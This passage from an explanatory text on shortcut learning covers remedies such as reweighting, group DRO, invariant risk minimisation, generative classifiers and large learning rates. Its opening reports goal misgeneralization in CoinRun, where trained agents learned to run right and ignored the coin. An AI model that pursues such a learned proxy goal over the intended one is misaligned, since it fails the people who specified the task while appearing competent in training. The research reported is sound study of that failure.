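Ties can also mislead networks that choose actions. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin.

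The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers then made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going through, which suggests that the agents had learned to go right rather than to go to the wall.

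An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident, so the success rate alone can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues broke the tie by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), the agents went for the coin much more often, and more random levels helped further. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere too.

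These figures don't give a general threshold. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Letting the cheese appear in a small region around the corner slightly weakened the link between cheese and location, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A few exceptions may be more effective in CoinRun because an agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward for that level.

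### New data that breaks the tie

For the digits, the developer needs both light 3s and dark 8s. Adding only light 3s would leave the rule "dark means 3" without exceptions, so a network could still misread every dark 8. Pan and colleagues' results in the first section suggest that the four combinations of digit and shade don't need equal numbers of images. Reversing light and dark in a random half of the training images, as described in the section on training variations, produces both missing combinations without collecting new images.

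The problem is harder to fix in X-rays because images from different sources differ in many ways at once. A developer who removes the markers still has to deal with differences in borders, posture and image processing. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images the same way as the images the system will receive in use. They also suggest predicting something closer to what the image shows, such as a score for how severe the signs of disease are.

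Ideally, each hospital would supply both positive and negative images, taken over the same period with the same equipment. Collecting data from similar places is not enough. The hospitals in Dataset II were in the same region, but all the negative images came from one collection and all the positive ones from another. More images from those two collections would leave the label tied to the collection. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise notes that extra data does not necessarily help, while more accurately labelled and less biased data can.

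Careful curation seems to reduce some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 X-ray collections with classifiers designed to detect particular shortcuts. The classifiers could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and by contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

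### Reweighting and the worst group

Even when the training set contains examples that break the tie, ordinary training may neglect them because they are few. Suppose 950 digits follow the usual pairing of digit and polarity and 50 break it. Some digits are smudged, so polarity helps a little on the 950. Three networks might have these average losses:

| Network relies on | Loss on the 950 | Loss on the 50 | Average over images | Average over groups | Worst group |
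|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.098 | 0.525 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.109 | 0.190 | 0.28 |
| Shape | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

Ordinary training minimises the average over images, so it favours the polarity network. Reweighting counts each group equally. With G groups, it minimises

(1/G) × [R₁(f) + … + R_G(f)]

where R_g is the average loss on group g. In this example, each of the 50 images counts 19 times as much as each of the 950, and the network that uses both features wins. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the largest group loss:

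max_g R_g(f)

This favours the shape network. A common implementation gives each group a weight, multiplies that weight by exp(ηR_g) at every step, where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With the polarity network's losses and η = 1, weights that start at 50% each become 28% for the large group and 72% for the small one. The 50 images in the small group therefore count for more in the next update.

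Neither method works when the variation is perfectly tied to the label. The original tied set contains only dark 3s and light 8s, and the polarity rule has zero loss on both groups, so its worst-group loss is also zero. As with the reweighting in the first section, the missing groups contain no images to weight.

Both methods can also fail if a flexible network memorises the 50 exceptions and uses polarity for everything else. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, however the examples are weighted, but it will still fail on new exceptions. Stopping training early or limiting the size of the network's weights makes memorisation less likely.

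Both methods also require someone to label each training image's group. Some alternatives, such as Just Train Twice, try to infer the groups instead. It trains an ordinary network for a short time, assumes that the images it gets wrong are those where the variation and the label don't follow the usual pairing, and trains a second network with those images repeated. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested this method without using group labels even to choose the settings. Accuracy on the worst group rose only from 32.2% to 32.9% on Waterbirds and fell from 50.5% to 42.1% on CelebA, where networks tend to predict hair colour from gender. A network can misclassify an image for many reasons, so its early errors are an unreliable guide to the groups.

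### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature but given it too little weight. In that case, the developer can repair the network with linear probing, described in the third section, using a smaller dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

For example, the linear classifier from the start of this section scores an image by adding its shape value to nine times its polarity value, with each value scaled to +1 or −1. In a balanced set, half of the 3s and half of the 8s are dark, so polarity doesn't help predict the digit. Training on that set moves the polarity weight to zero. A dark 8, which used to score −1 + 9 = 8, now scores −1, so the classifier labels it correctly.

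The balanced set can be fairly small because the last layer has few weights, but it must include images from all four cells. The method also fails if the earlier layers never learned to separate a 3 from an 8. This is a real risk after training on data where polarity is perfectly tied to the label, because the network can classify those images by polarity without learning shape.

Li and colleagues include a version of this method in their comparison, but without group labels they could balance only the classes. This version raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 50.5% to 68.9% and slightly lowered it on Waterbirds, from 32.2% to 31.6%. Balancing the classes breaks the tie between a variation and the label only when the tie comes partly from unequal class sizes. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method works with a properly balanced set.

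### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses differences between sources of data, which it calls environments. The idea is that the relation between a digit's shape and its label should be the same everywhere, while the strength of a shortcut varies. IRM looks for features Φ such that one classifier w is the best possible one in every environment at once:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) for every environment e

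This is hard to compute directly. The usual approximation multiplies the network's score by a number w, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty if changing w would lower the loss in any environment:

Σ_e [R_e + λ × (dR_e/dw)²]

Suppose two scanners, A and B, supply equal numbers of digits. Some digits are badly smudged, so shape gives the right answer for only 80% of the images from each scanner. Polarity matches the digit in 90% of A's images and 70% of B's. The last two columns show the slope dR_e/dw when each rule's score is scaled to best fit the combined data.

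| Rule | Right on A | Right on B | Right overall | Slope on A | Slope on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Polarity | 90% | 70% | 80% | −0.14 | +0.14 |

Ordinary training does not favour either rule, because they are equally accurate overall and the two slopes for polarity cancel out. IRM squares the slopes before adding them, so they no longer cancel and polarity is penalised. The polarity rule would need to be more confident on A and less confident on B, which shows that polarity's relation to the label is not stable.

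The developer must know which environment each image came from, but does not have to label its polarity. The shortcut must also vary in strength between environments. If polarity matched the digit perfectly for both scanners, the polarity rule would look as stable as a rule based on shape. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might also help their agents, but they did not test this.

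Even when the tie is imperfect, IRM's penalty can have almost no effect on large networks. These networks can fit all their training images almost perfectly, which brings the loss and its slope close to zero in every environment.

Another problem is that shortcuts can cancel out. Suppose the width of the border also predicts the digit, with 70% accuracy on A and 90% on B, and errs independently of polarity. A rule that adds the two clues together behaves identically on both scanners. On each, both clues are right for 63% of images, both are wrong for 3%, and they conflict for the rest. The combined rule therefore passes the test, though it could fail on a third scanner. The more shortcuts there are, the more environments the developer needs to expose such combinations.

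IRM can also reject the intended feature if its relation to the label varies. This could easily happen with chest X-rays, since Rafferty and Rajan found many labelling errors in public datasets, and different hospitals may make different errors. Ye and colleagues' comparison in the first section is also a reason to be cautious about special training methods in general.

A related approach, domain adaptation, trains a network to learn features that carry no information about an image's source. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work when the source is perfectly tied to the label. In Dataset II, the source and the diagnosis coincide, so features that carry no information about the source also carry none about the disease.

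### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, P(y | x), and can stop learning once a shortcut predicts the label well. A generative classifier instead learns how likely the image is for each label, P(x | y), and chooses the label with the largest

P(x | y) × P(y)

To model a whole image of a 3, it has to learn the shape of the digit as well as its polarity.

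Li and colleagues built image classifiers of this kind from diffusion models, the type of image generator that Singhal and colleagues used to score images. For each possible label, the model predicts the noise that was added to the image, and the classifier chooses the label with the smallest error. For text, they used a language model and chose the label that made the text most likely.

They compared these classifiers with ordinary training and three remedies on five benchmarks. None of the methods used group labels, and all models started from random weights. The hard test was the worst group in Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments (online comments that may be toxic), a new hospital in Camelyon (tissue slides), and the worst region in later years in FMoW (satellite images).

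| Benchmark | Ordinary training, familiar data | Ordinary training, hard test | Best of three remedies, hard test | Generative, familiar data | Generative, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
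| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on every hard test, beating ordinary training by 8 to 47 points. But they beat the best alternative on CelebA by only half a point, and their gain on CivilComments came with a loss of nearly 11 points on familiar data. The comparison also leaves out group DRO and last-layer retraining with group labels, which a developer with such labels would want to consider.

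The image models had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary network. Size probably doesn't explain the results, because larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues compared models with the same design and size, and the generative version scored 61.4% on the worst group, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary version. The ordinary version scored 35.4% when it was also trained to model the text without reference to the label, so learning to generate text was not enough by itself.

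To find out why the method works, the researchers studied a simple case with an intended feature, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many features of pure noise. Their generative classifier was linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. With enough data and independent features, it gives each feature the weight

(difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

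The intended feature has class averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so its weight is 2 / 0.0225 ≈ 89. A shortcut with values of ±1 has class averages of ±0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36 ≈ 4.4. The classifier relies mostly on the intended feature because that feature varies less within each class. In the experiments, the classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands.

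By the same formula, the advantage disappears if the intended feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, because its weight then falls to about 5.6, close to the shortcut's. In the experiment with that value, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data. If the shortcut always agrees with the label, its variance is zero and its weight grows without limit, so this generative classifier would depend on it completely. The diffusion models are far more complex, but they also cannot identify a perfectly consistent feature as the wrong one.

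Their main practical drawback is the amount of computation they need to classify an image. With ten possible digits and 100 samples of noise, one image takes 1,000 runs of the network. Li and colleagues say that classification currently takes an impractical amount of computation, especially with diffusion models, though each model took only two to three days to train on a single graphics processor.

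### Large learning rates

A much easier option is to change the learning rate, the size of each step in gradient descent. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with large learning rates relied less on shortcuts.

Some of their datasets clearly resemble the tied digits. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a digit usually reveals which digit it is. In Double MNIST, each image contains two digits and the label is that of the dimmer one, but the brighter one usually matches it. In both datasets, 2.5% of the training images break the tie. The share is 10% in two datasets based on CIFAR-10 photographs and in a version of Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons. The researchers also used CelebA and Waterbirds.

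Across these datasets, accuracy on the balanced test sets or the worst group generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The effect appeared in several network designs, including a pretrained transformer. Large learning rates also matched or beat changes to other common settings, such as batch size or weight decay, on robustness, use of the intended feature and how easily the network could be compressed. The main figures put each measure on its own normalised scale, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

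Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect as a kind of automatic reweighting. Networks learn the shortcut first, and large steps quickly make their scores larger and thus more confident. Suppose a network with two classes uses only the shortcut and gives every image a score of size k. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−k)) on an image that follows the tie and log(1 + e^k) on one that breaks it. If 2.5% of the images break the tie, their share of the total loss is:

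| Score size k | Loss, follows the tie | Loss, breaks the tie | Share of total loss from the 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 95% |

When a network confidently relies on the shortcut, nearly all its loss comes from the images that break the tie. A large update then pushes it away from the shortcut, whereas small updates can let it keep the shortcut and gradually memorise the exceptions. In the experiments, networks whose loss came more heavily from the exceptions at some point in training were also more accurate on balanced tests. This supports the explanation, but it is only a correlation. If no training images break the tie, there are no exceptions to give more weight to, whatever the learning rate.

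The developer still has to choose a learning rate, and an ordinary held-out set is a poor guide because the few images that break the tie barely affect its overall score. A test set with equal numbers in all four cells avoids this problem, but it has to be large enough. With 50 images in a cell, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points takes 400 images per cell.
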